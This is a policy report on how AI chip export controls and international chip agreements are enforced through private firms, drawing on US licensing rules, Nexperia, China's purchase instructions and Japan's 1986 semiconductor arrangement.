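# Enforcing chip export controls and chip agreements when governments cannot direct private firms

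## How AI chips are sold and how exports are controlled

AI chips are processors built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Nvidia's H100 is a well-known example. Export controls forbid firms to send certain AI chips to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses, without a government's permission. The United States has restricted sales of chips like the H100 to China since October 2022. Governments can also agree with one another to limit, share out or supervise the chips. Private firms have to carry out both the controls and the agreements, and many of them operate in countries whose governments did not write the rules and may not want to enforce them.

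An H100 chip may pass through several companies before it reaches a data centre in Malaysia. A Californian company designs it, a Taiwanese company makes it, and a server builder puts it into a machine. A distributor then sells the machine to a reseller, which sells it to the firm that runs the data centre. The US government has authority over the designer, Taiwan's over the factory and Malaysia's over the data centre, but no government has authority over the whole supply chain. Smugglers can make a great deal of money from these gaps. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men, including a co-founder of the American server builder Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of the company's servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025.

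### From the designer to the data centre

Nvidia designs its chips but relies on foundries, factories that make chips to other companies' designs, to manufacture them. Its main foundry for AI chips is TSMC in Taiwan. Packaging firms then join the finished chip to its memory and test it. Foundries and packagers deal with designers and seldom with the eventual users, so the danger at this stage is that a designer will place an order on behalf of someone the rules exclude. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) addresses that danger. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), it introduced reporting duties, a form for vetting customers, and lists of approved designers and packagers. If the designer lacks approved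 status, the foundry must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip until it can show otherwise. The foundry therefore keeps a file on the designer but not on the chip's eventual user.

Some data centre operators buy chips directly from Nvidia. Others buy from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE, or through distributors and resellers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, count only a few major distributors, including TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. These distributors rarely sell to end customers. They supply resellers, which are smaller firms scattered around the world, and chips become hard to track once resellers have them.

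Each sale passes the chip to a new holder, so the name on the designer's invoice may not show where the chip ends up. Nvidia had to estimate how much of the data centre revenue it booked from companies headquartered in Taiwan was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe. Its estimate for fiscal year 2026 was 76%.

Many different parties create records as chips are sold and shipped. Sellers have contracts, purchase orders and invoices. Carriers hold tracking data and issue an air waybill or a bill of lading, which describes the cargo and names the parties. Warehouses write receiving reports. Before goods leave the United States, the exporter must also file the details of the shipment electronically with the US government, and export control, customs and census officials can all consult the filing. A server that goes directly from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in Malaysia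 does not generate this filing, because it is not shipped from the United States.

Records are thinnest once chips reach a data centre. Avellar and Grunewald point out that US rules do not generally require data centres to keep an inventory of their controlled chips, and that the government's own figures add up past shipments without showing which chips are installed today. Data centres that had joined a pre-approval scheme did have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, but the November 2026 rule abolished that scheme, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The same rule requires exporters to obtain and keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Those records concern the people who use the chips, many of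 whom rent computing power over a network from another country.

Nobody has access to every firm's files, which would in principle be enough to reconstruct a single chip's journey. Avellar and Grunewald judge that fully tracing every chip is not feasible, and add that firms can forge documents or hide behind obscure corporate structures.

### What an export licence is

A licence is a government's permission to send stated goods to a stated recipient for a stated purpose. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, grants or refuses licences for civilian goods that also have military uses. It also writes the rules, called the Export Administration Regulations, and investigates breaches. In 2025 it processed about 30,500 applications, taking an average of 62 days for each. Its staff also carry out end-use checks, which are visits or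 inquiries to confirm that goods are where the buyer declared. They carried out 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, nearly all after shipment. These totals cover all controlled items, not only chips.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the regulations, covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Shipping a server from California to Malaysia is an export. If the Malaysian buyer sends it on to Thailand, that is a reexport. If the buyer sells it to another firm in Malaysia, that is an in-country transfer, which may also need a licence. Reexports and in-country transfers can happen without any American firm taking part. The US government's position is that "the law follows the goods", and the foreign direct product rule extends this claim to goods made abroad with American technology.

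Officials do not judge every application by the same test. Under a presumption of denial the answer is no unless the applicant can make an exceptional case, while under case-by-case review the outcome is open. The difference is large in practice, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) shows what a government can ask for in return for the friendlier test. A firm that wants to sell chips of the H200 class to China must certify, among other things, that

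- American customers will not wait longer for their own orders as a result;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships for use in the United States;
- the recipient screens its own customers, so that no barred party can use the chips over a network;
- an independent laboratory in the United States has tested samples from the shipment.

The applicant must also list any remote users who are located in China, Russia, Iran or several other countries, or whose parent companies are. The more lenient test applies only to exports from the United States, so a chip made in Taiwan must first be shipped there to qualify. An application to send the same chip to China from a third country still faces a presumption of denial.

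Much of this serves to gather information. BIS cannot easily find out who rents time on a server in Shanghai, but it can make finding out a condition of the seller's licence. The seller's answer may be untrue, and BIS reserves the right to check it by any method it chooses.

### What a control attaches to

A control can attach to the goods, the destination, the user or the use, and most real rules combine several of these.

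For the goods, the main yardstick is total processing performance, or TPP. US rules define it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second. The 2 is there because a multiplication and an addition count as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip works on. Chips generally run faster on shorter numbers, at some cost in precision, and multiplying by the bit length cancels most of that gain, so that a maker cannot slip under a limit by quoting a different format. An H100 performs roughly 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of just under 16,000. It is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, and the product comes out the same. The figure fits a conversion by TechCrunch, cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips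 Abroad* (2026), of 12 million TPP into about 750 H100s.

TPP leaves out some features that matter to buyers, such as memory. The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100, but its larger and faster memory makes it better at running large models. This helps explain why the January 2026 policy sets ceilings on both TPP (21,000) and memory bandwidth (6,500 gigabytes per second).

Controls on destinations group countries into lists. Before November 2026, exporting an advanced AI chip to any of about 40 countries required a licence, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The strictest controls apply to Macau and a group of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Controls on users apply to a company wherever it operates. One kind is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may not receive specified goods without a licence. Another covers any company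 that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another embargoed country, even if the chips are going to a branch in Europe. Controls on use cover what the buyer plans to do with the goods, such as building a supercomputer or making advanced chips.

At the start of November 2026, a reseller could have sold H100s to the Malaysian data centre without a licence if its operator was a Malaysian company with no forbidden purpose. If the operator had been a Chinese company's subsidiary, the same sale would have needed a licence, with a presumption of denial. Since 19 November, a sale to the Malaysian company has needed a licence too, because Malaysia is now on the list of destinations, but a sale to an American-owned operator generally does not need one.

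Some of these controls are easier to enforce than others. A laboratory can measure a chip's TPP, and shipping papers, if accurate, normally show its destination. Finding a company's ultimate parent means tracing its ownership, often through foreign registers. A chip's use can be observed only after it is installed and running, by which time it may have changed hands four or five times. As the rules have shifted from controlling goods towards controlling uses, they have come to depend more on what foreign firms know and are willing to disclose.

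### The US rules since 2022

- October 2022: BIS cut Chinese companies off from high-end AI chips, from the tools for making such chips and from the components of those tools, according to Brookings' *Ball game’s over*.
- October 2023: BIS brought in less capable chips by dropping its test of how fast a chip exchanges data with others in favour of one based on performance density (computing power for the chip's area), and it extended licensing to 43 countries to stop purchases through third parties, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* sets out.
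- January 2025: in its last days the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the whole world into three tiers, with free access for close allies and a presumption of denial for China and similar countries.
- May 2025: the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, though the foundry rule issued a day after it stayed in force.
- January 2026: BIS moved chips of the H200 class from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China.
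- November 2026: BIS extended licensing to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies and to five more countries, Malaysia among them, and formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

US export policy has changed direction. In 2025 BIS restricted the H20, which Nvidia had been selling to China without a licence, and within a year it had created a way to sell China the stronger H200. A firm that plans a data centre several years ahead has to guess which rules will apply when the chips arrive.

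### Controls, agreements and the three parties

All of the rules in that list are export controls, so they are one state's law. The state can change them on its own, and a firm that breaks them commits an offence. A chip agreement is a promise between states. If a firm does what the agreement was meant to prevent, the government that made the promise is in breach, but the firm may have broken no law. Examples include the 1986 semiconductor agreement between the United States and Japan, and recent trade agreements in which, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, several countries have agreed to align their export controls with American ones and cooperate on enforcement.

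In practice, export controls get mixed up with trade negotiations because governments can use the controls to bargain. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by organisations on the Entity List. Less than two months later it suspended the change for a year in response to trade talks with China, Miller & Chevalier note. The November 2026 rule came out just as President Trump was leaving for a meeting with President Xi, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

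Three parties appear in nearly every case. The controlling state, usually the United States for AI chips, wants the restriction or agreement kept. The host government governs the country where the firm, factory or data centre is based. The firm makes, sells, holds or rents out the chips. When the controlling state is also the host government, as the United States is for Nvidia, the problem is ordinary law enforcement. If a Malaysian reseller holds the chips, BIS can fine the reseller on its own authority, but the United States needs an extradition to arrest the reseller's director, and usually needs the Malaysian government's cooperation to read its books or enter its warehouse.

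None of the three is quite a single actor, either. BIS said the November 2026 rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that US agencies had disagreed over whether to issue the rule at all. A host government can also have its own reasons to look into its data centres. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centre operators there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use.

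## What it means that a government cannot direct its firms

When controlled chips leave a country for a forbidden buyer, the country's government may say it could not have stopped them. Perhaps no law allowed it to forbid the sale, or a law existed but officials had too few inspectors or too little information to apply it. Or the government could have acted but preferred to keep the firm's investment and goodwill. These cases look much the same to a foreign government, because in each one the chips are gone and nobody has paid a fine.

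The remedy depends on why a government cannot direct its firms. A government without legal authority needs a new law, one without capacity needs staff, data and money, and one without the will needs a reason to act. For example, training customs officers achieves little if their minister has told them to ignore violations.

### Authority, capacity and will

Authority is the easiest to check, because laws and court rulings are usually public. Officials' wording also helps, because an order normally cites a legal basis and threatens a penalty, while a request does neither. Japan's trade ministry, MITI, relied largely on requests when it tried to manage chip prices in the 1980s. But a gap in the law is weak evidence that a government cannot direct its firms if it could fill the gap quickly and has not tried. Malaysia filled such a gap in 2025 by requiring permits for exports of American AI chips.

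An outsider can judge a government's capacity to enforce chip rules by comparing them with laws it plainly wants to enforce, which is more useful than counting inspectors and looking at budgets. If customs officers also fail to collect import duties, which the state needs for revenue, their failure to catch chip smugglers is probably not deliberate. Another sign of weak capacity is that breaches fall when the government receives help. Four years after the signing of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half the member states had fully reported their consumption of those chemicals. According to *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), an expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that could not comply without technical help. Rich states also fall short, as inspectors in Iraq discovered when they found that its nuclear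 weapons programme had used suppliers in the United States and West Germany, which both had strong reasons to control such exports and the means to do so.

A government that lacks the will to enforce controls tends to enforce them selectively. It pursues foreign or unpopular firms and spares well-connected ones, or it acts within days when its own interests are at stake and otherwise takes years. It may turn down offers of help, though a government can have honest reasons for keeping foreign inspectors out. Over time, a lack of will can also lead to a lack of capacity, which makes the two hard to tell apart. A ministry that chooses to leave its export control office with five employees for a decade lacks the capacity to enforce controls.

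### Voluntary and involuntary defection

The political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) described international negotiators as playing at two tables, one with foreign governments and the other with the people at home whose consent or cooperation the deal requires. He uses "ratification" for any domestic process, formal or informal, that a deal needs before it can take effect. Ratification fails, for example, if labour unions refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme that their government has negotiated with the International Monetary Fund. By the same definition, it also fails if a chip company goes on selling after its government has promised restraint.

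Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government breaks its word because it gains by doing so, from involuntary defection, in which it cannot keep its word because ratification has failed. For example, American negotiators agreed in the 1960s to abolish a method of valuing imports called the American Selling Price, but Congress did not approve the change. Similarly, Japan's Prime Minister Sato could not keep a promise he made to President Nixon about textiles.

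Defection seems to be involuntary when a government lacks the authority or capacity to keep an agreement and voluntary when it lacks the will, but this also depends on what the government knew when it made the promise. Putnam notes in a footnote that his account assumes negotiators are unsure what their side will accept, since if they knew for certain, they would never propose a deal that was bound to fail. A government that promises to limit its firms' chip sales, knowing that it has no law for the purpose and no plan to pass one, cannot claim to have been surprised, so its breach is closer to voluntary defection.

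Governments also have reasons to exaggerate their weakness. Putnam warns that a negotiator may pass off a voluntary defection as an involuntary one, because an involuntary one does less harm to relations. In negotiations, a minister who can plausibly say that parliament or industry will accept nothing more often gets better terms. The main check on such exaggeration is reputation. If a government regularly claims it cannot deliver, other governments will trust its next promise less.

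### Help or punishment

Scholars have disagreed since the 1990s about how states should respond when another state breaches an agreement. Chayes and Chayes assume that states tend to keep their agreements, because reconsidering every commitment takes effort, negotiation has usually brought the text closer to each side's interests, and officials feel bound by law. They admit that nobody can prove either this assumption or the opposing one, that states cheat whenever it suits them. They argue that deliberate violations are rare and that most breaches come from unclear wording, limited capacity, or the time it takes to change an economy. If so, clearer terms and practical help do more good than sanctions, which are expensive, hard to organise and of doubtful effect.

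Their argument is most persuasive for agreements about private conduct. Only governments test nuclear weapons, and any government can refrain from testing them in the atmosphere. But a promise to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30% depends on power stations and drivers, so the state must pass laws, write detailed regulations and build an agency to enforce them. Controlling chip sales requires the same steps because private firms make the sales.

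The best objection comes from *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996), which points out that states choose which agreements to sign. Its example is school orchestras that make few mistakes even after losing most of their rehearsals. The rehearsals may have been useless, or the orchestras may have switched to easier music. Similarly, a good record of compliance may only mean that states avoid difficult promises. The paper calls an agreement deep if it requires states to depart far from what they would have done without it, and argues that deep agreements need punishment for violations.

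Their model has two states that agree to cut tariffs. If one cheats, the other abandons the agreement for T periods. Cheating does not pay as long as

g ≤ b(δ + δ² + … + δᵀ)

where g is the extra gain from cheating for one period, b is what the agreement is worth to the state in each period, and δ is the weight it gives to the next period compared with the present one. Downs and colleagues set δ at 0.95 and start from tariffs of 100%. To sustain a 5% cut, the threat must last two periods, which would cost the cheat about 1.85 times b. The temptation g grows faster than b as the cuts get deeper. At a cut of about 37% the punishment has to last for ever, at a cost of 19 times b, and no longer threat is available to support anything deeper.

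They also describe breaches that neither confusion nor incapacity explains well. While bound by the Washington naval treaty of the 1920s, Japan and Italy each built a cruiser about 20% larger than announced. Most violations of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade happened because governments gained politically from protecting domestic industries.

The theory of Downs and colleagues is weaker for chips than for tariffs, because governments set tariffs themselves and can lower them again when the punishment hurts. If a government has no power over a chip company, punishing the government doesn't affect the company's profits. Downs and colleagues could answer that a threatened government will acquire the powers it lacks. This is sometimes right, but the legislature has to feel the threat as well as the minister. The theory is also hard to test, because nobody can observe what states would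 have done without an agreement. Several arms treaties from the end of the Cold War made large cuts without provisions for punishment, and Downs and colleagues have to suggest that the Soviet collapse made those cuts less of a sacrifice than they looked.

Oil tankers may be the closest parallel to chips in this literature, since private firms do the polluting and their ships sail under many flags. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but actual discharges were three to thirty times the limit or more. New rules then required separate tanks for ballast water, and ports could detain or turn away a ship without the right certificate. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, and compliance became almost perfect. Advocates of clear terms and openness and advocates of punishment both claim this success, because inspectors could easily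 check for the tanks and the penalty fell directly on the firm, whether or not the country whose flag the ship flew could control it.

An agreement to limit AI chips would require a large change in behavior, because companies would have to give up sales worth billions of dollars. Helping weak agencies would make the agreement easier to keep, but probably would not be enough to make it last.

### Nexperia: one firm under two governments

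Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, intervened under the Goods Availability Act, which no minister had invoked since 1952. He said he had serious indications that the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was improperly moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a company of his own. *European vehicle production at risk after Nexperia governance dispute* (Mishra, 2025) reported that for one year Nexperia could not relocate parts of the business, dismiss executives or take other major decisions without the government's consent.

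In August 2025, an outsider would probably have concluded that the Dutch government could not do this. The Goods Availability Act allows ministers to order the owners of goods to keep them available for emergencies. Karremans read it as letting him block or reverse company decisions, but the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) found no explanation of that power in the text. The government's own lawyer told an Amsterdam court that it was "by no means certain" that Nexperia would obey the order, according to NL Times. At the request of members of Nexperia's board, the same court suspended Zhang and put all but one of the company's shares under a trustee. The court acted independently, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025).

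China responded by banning exports from Nexperia's sites in the country. The plant in Dongguan had handled about 70% of the company's shipments, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026), and carmakers including Honda had to stop some production. Beijing lifted the ban after President Trump met President Xi in late October, and on 19 November Karremans suspended his order as a gesture of goodwill. His legal authority had not changed in those seven weeks, but China's retaliation had made it harder to use.

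Suspending the order did not restore the Dutch head office's control of Nexperia's Chinese unit. In February 2026, The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* reported that the head office had complained that the unit was ignoring its instructions. Since then, a Dongguan court has frozen about $315 million of assets at Wingtech's request. In November, the Amsterdam court told Wingtech to withdraw its Chinese claims or risk penalties of up to €300 million, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Wingtech says it will appeal and that the ruling has no legal effect in China. Nexperia has booked $1.18 billion in one-off losses after losing control of five Chinese subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026).

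The Netherlands could therefore direct Nexperia's operations in Nijmegen but not those in Dongguan. For a chip agreement, knowing which factories, warehouses and accounts a government can reach is more useful than knowing whether it controls a company.

### China's instructions not to buy

China has also reportedly stopped firms from buying chips that American law would have allowed. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the country's internet regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Some of the companies had planned to order tens of thousands. In January 2026 Reuters reported that customs officials had been turning away the more powerful H200. Later that month it reported that Beijing had approved some purchases.

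If these reports are right, China is able and willing to control what its largest technology companies buy, even without a published order. It would then be hard for China to claim that it could not stop the same companies from exceeding an agreed limit. That claim would be more believable for small resellers and smugglers, who are not in direct contact with the regulator.

Other states cannot easily rely on a government's unpublished instructions to its firms, because the government can deny them or withdraw them without notice, and sales figures alone do not show whether they exist. Chinese orders for an Nvidia chip might fall because of an instruction from Beijing, a delayed licence in Washington or a better offer from Huawei. Internal company messages or consistent accounts from several buyers would be better evidence, but foreign governments seldom have either.

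### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies agreed to monitor their most advanced models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method.

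The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

Washington may have relied on the accord partly because it lacks the authority to impose such checks. But Trump has also resisted new AI rules and said that companies should police themselves, so his administration has shown little wish to acquire more authority. According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If a company misses a deadline, the government's response will be better evidence of its will than the signing was. The accord's commitments concern the safety of models and do not limit how many chips anyone may buy or use.

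### What Washington could deliver

If the United States agreed with another state to limit AI computing power, it could keep some parts of the agreement much more reliably than others. It has clear authority over exports, so it could keep a promise to license no more than a certain number of chips for a certain country, although smuggling might still bring the number that arrive above that limit.

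Limits at home would be harder to impose. Congress has not passed a law that lets the government cap how many AI chips an American company may buy or how much computing power it may use to train a model. The nearest substitute is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which allows the president to put defence orders first and to allocate materials for national defence, but restricts his power to control the distribution of goods in the civilian market. A president who used the act to ration chips between Google and Meta would be stretching the powers it grants, and the companies could sue. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress.

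The same act has proved more useful for gathering information. The Biden administration used it in 2023 to order AI developers to report their largest training runs and computing clusters, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Without such reports or chip inventories from data centres, officials would struggle to show a foreign partner that the country was within its limit.

The president could instead ask the companies for voluntary promises, as in September. The other state would then depend on firms that had no obligation to it, and if one of them broke its promise, the US government could truthfully say that it had no power to intervene. Putnam would call this an involuntary defection, though the president could have foreseen it when he signed the agreement.

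A formal treaty would be firmer, but it needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate, and the United States makes most of its international agreements by other means. Congress can also override a treaty later. Chayes and Chayes cite a 1972 case in which a federal appeals court held that the other branches can then do nothing about it. A state about to limit its computing power in exchange for American limits would have good reason to ask Congress to pass the necessary law first.

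## Japan's 1986 price rules and official pressure without legal force

In 1986 Japan promised the United States that it would act against its chip makers' low export prices, although it had little legal power to tell the companies what to charge. The trade ministry, MITI, relied on administrative guidance, which consists of official requests that are not legally binding but may carry pressure. Chip makers ignored much of the guidance at first but later followed it. By then Japan was in breach of international trade law, and the companies risked antitrust suits for complying.

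### The trade cases of 1985

The dispute was mainly about two kinds of memory chip, DRAMs and EPROMs. DRAMs hold the data a computer is working on, and EPROMs store programs and can be erased and rewritten. Irwin (1996) reports in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* that Japanese firms raised their share of the world DRAM market from under 30% in 1978 to 75% in 1986, while the American share fell from 70% to 20%. Chip prices collapsed in 1985 when demand for computers slowed. Of the American companies that sold DRAMs on the open market, only Texas Instruments and Micron kept making them.

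American producers sought help under two kinds of trade law. On 14 June 1985 their trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, filed a petition under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US government retaliate against foreign trade practices it considers unfair. The petition mostly concerned barriers to selling chips in Japan. Producers also used antidumping law. A firm dumps goods if it sells them abroad for less than it charges at home or less than they cost to make. If dumped imports harm an American industry, the United States can add a duty to make up the difference. Micron brought a case over 64K DRAMs, which store about 64,000 bits, on 24 June. Intel, AMD and National Semiconductor brought another over EPROMs in September. In December the Commerce Department opened a third, over DRAMs of 256K and above, without a company complaint.

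In March 1986 the Commerce Department announced provisional dumping margins of 20% to 109% for the larger DRAMs and 22% to 188% for EPROMs. The department based the margins on its own estimates of what the chips should have cost, and Irwin doubts that the margins prove Japanese firms were losing money. In the 64K case, the only firm that supplied verifiable profit figures had earned more than the 8% minimum profit assumed under the law.

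Duties would have raised prices only in the United States. American computer makers would have paid more than their foreign competitors, and Japanese chip makers could have kept selling cheaply everywhere else. The American side therefore refused when MITI offered a price floor only for shipments to the United States. The two governments reached a broader five-year deal on 30 July 1986 and signed it on 2 September. One part covered access to the Japanese market, with a secret letter about a 20% share for foreign producers, and the other covered prices.

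### Two promises about prices

For sales in the United States, the Japanese companies themselves signed suspension agreements with the Commerce Department, so called because they suspended the antidumping cases. GAO's *Observations on the U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Arrangement* (1987), a report by the audit office of Congress, explains that Commerce calculated a minimum price for each company every quarter, using cost data that the company supplied and Commerce could audit. A company with low costs could therefore charge less than its rivals. A company that sold below its minimum risked reviving the antidumping case and the duties.

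The Japanese government undertook to "take appropriate actions available under laws and regulations in Japan" to prevent exports below each company's fair value. This promise appears in the *Arrangement between the Government of Japan and the Government of the United States* (1986), which the United States submitted under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the world trade treaty of the time. For exports to other countries, Japan undertook only to "monitor, as appropriate, costs and export prices", though it would do so "in order to prevent dumping". American officials believed that this obliged Japan to stop the dumping, but MITI later denied that it did. Irwin thinks that the stated purpose implied at least some responsibility.

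The second promise was weaker partly because MITI had wanted to avoid specific commitments on third countries, and partly because American law could not support a stronger one. Commerce could threaten a company with duties on chips arriving in California but not on chips going from Osaka to Singapore, so for those sales Washington had to rely on the Japanese government's promise. Matsushita (1987) points out in *A Japanese View of United States Trade Laws* that Singapore's law determines whether a sale there counts as dumping.

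Japan had no statute that let MITI simply set chip prices or order a factory to produce less. It did have laws for restricting exports, and Matsushita notes that one of them let the ministry fix binding export prices once exporters had formed an agreement among themselves. But an openly binding price floor would have broken GATT's rules. The European Economic Community, a forerunner of the European Union, later argued that Japan used requests to get a result it could not lawfully have ordered.

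### What MITI did

Chip makers had to report their costs for each product periodically so that MITI could compare them with prices in sixteen markets outside the United States and find out who was selling too cheaply. According to GATT's *Japan* (1988), the panel report on the European complaint, the ministry also met with producers and exporters in September 1986 and in March and May 1987 to ask them not to dump. It repeated the request to companies that did not comply.

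Exporters had a legal duty to report their prices. Anyone who failed to report, or reported falsely, faced up to six months in prison or a fine of up to 200,000 yen, then about $1,300. Dealers that exported chips also had to declare where the chips had come from, which let officials trace a cheap sale back to the manufacturer. An exporter that truthfully reported a price far below cost committed no offence, though MITI would then contact the company to express its concern.

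Each quarter MITI also sent questionnaires to all the manufacturers and the main users, consulted a committee that included both, and then published a forecast of supply and demand. Companies were expected to keep their production roughly in line with the forecast. Japan maintained that it never gave individual companies a quota.

By early 1987 the forecasts had become requests for specific cuts. In March a MITI official announced "strong administrative guidance" to limit production of 256K DRAMs to 111.8 million between April and June, a cut of 32%, according to Associated Press' *Japan Orders Microchip Cuts in Effort to Block U.S. Sanctions*. MITI also asked for a 21% cut in EPROMs. The Associated Press described the 32% as a fall from the preceding quarter, but Japan measured it from the last quarter of 1986 in a paper it gave the US government. MITI had already asked for a 23% cut from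 that level for January to March, so on Japan's figures the new target was only about 12% below the previous one.

MITI's other means of pressure was the export licence. Japan already required licences for chips under COCOM, an arrangement among Western allies to keep sensitive technology from communist countries. From November 1986, officials examined costs and prices before issuing a licence. Exporters could avoid this by splitting a large order into several small ones, because shipments worth less than one million yen needed no licence. In January 1987 MITI lowered the threshold to 50,000 yen, or a little over $300. The number of applications almost doubled, and some took several months.

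Japan told the panel that the delays were purely administrative and that it had never refused a licence because of a price, but Irwin writes that delays could "unexpectedly arise" for uncooperative firms. Even if Japan's account was true, the delays could still put pressure on exporters to raise prices, because some exporters, as Japan admitted, had come to believe that low prices were holding up their licences. In November 1987 MITI separated the two procedures, so that a low price could no longer delay a licence.

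### How firms and dealers responded

In the United States, Japanese companies kept to their minimum prices. The first minimums were very high, which GAO attributes to the companies' initial refusal to supply cost data and Irwin to old production figures. By late September 1986, the American price of a 256K DRAM had almost doubled. Many customers bought elsewhere. A spokesman for one electronics firm told GAO he believed nobody had ever bought chips in the United States at those first prices.

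They could buy elsewhere because chips were still cheap in Japan and Southeast Asia. Brokers bought them in Japan, outside the manufacturers' usual distribution channels, and resold them abroad. GAO could find no reliable data on the size of this grey market. Some traders reportedly flew chips to Canada or Mexico and smuggled them into the United States by car. Irwin repeats an estimate that the boot of a car held about 25,000 chips, so a price difference of about $2 a chip could make a single trip worth more than $40,000.

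Manufacturers were slow to cooperate too. Irwin writes that their trade association felt MITI had abandoned them in the negotiations, and suggests that this made them less willing to follow the ministry's guidance. One of the least cooperative firms was reportedly the Japanese subsidiary of Texas Instruments, an American company that stood to gain from higher DRAM prices. In March 1987 the Central Intelligence Agency lured sales agents of the Japanese firm Oki into selling DRAMs in Hong Kong below the minimum prices set for the American market. US officials then showed the invoices to Japanese negotiators.

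The Commerce Department calculated that, at the end of February 1987, Japanese DRAMs were selling in third countries at an average of 59% of fair value. By then, MITI had spent almost six months asking companies not to dump. Its requests had not stopped the dumping, though the larger production cuts had only just begun.

Third-country prices rose over the rest of the year, and by November the US government was satisfied that the dumping had stopped. MITI's production cuts probably contributed. Los Angeles Times' *Japan Eases Production Curb on Computer Chips* reported in June 1987 that the cuts had reduced Japan's output of memory chips by about 20%. The United States had also imposed tariffs on other Japanese goods in April, which Irwin believes persuaded companies to take MITI more seriously. Demand for personal computers was recovering too. At the end of March, Hitachi was already taking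 orders for chips it would not make until the last quarter of the year. Because these three causes overlapped, the price figures cannot isolate the effect of MITI's guidance.

The agreement required each company to cover its own costs, so efficient producers could have kept their prices low and taken business from the others. MITI instead asked for uniform production cuts, which held back efficient and inefficient producers alike. American customers began to order more chips than they needed because they feared a shortage. In June MITI allowed 10% more 256K DRAMs and EPROMs, and nearly 50% more of the new one-megabit DRAMs. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained of artificial shortages. Irwin finds the complaint baffling, since selling fewer chips was the natural way to raise their price.

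### When a request counts as a government measure

The European Community complained to GATT in February 1987 that Japan was raising the price of chips for European buyers. Article XI of the treaty forbids members to restrict imports or exports by any means other than duties, taxes or charges, subject to some exceptions. Japan replied that it was only watching prices, that companies were free to ignore its requests, and that the treaty did not cover a company's private decision to charge more. Its representatives said Japanese society was "not so feudalistic" that companies would readily accept such requests.

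The Europeans asked how watching prices could prevent dumping. They also argued that if government requests could never break the rules, countries that relied on informal pressure would have an unfair advantage over countries that passed laws.

The GATT panel agreed that a request did not have to be binding to fall under Article XI, which applies to "measures", whereas other parts of the treaty refer to laws and regulations. Japan's own argument in an earlier dispute over farm products also counted against it. Japan had needed its administrative guidance to count as a government measure in that case, and had argued that it did not matter whether effective guidance was mandatory.

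The panel accepted that some requests are too slight to count. It decided that two conditions had to be met:

- there were reasonable grounds to believe that companies had sufficient incentives to comply, or disincentives to refuse;
- the restriction depended essentially on action by the government.

The panel reasoned that if both conditions were met, the request worked the same way as an order, and the difference between them was "only one of form and not of substance".

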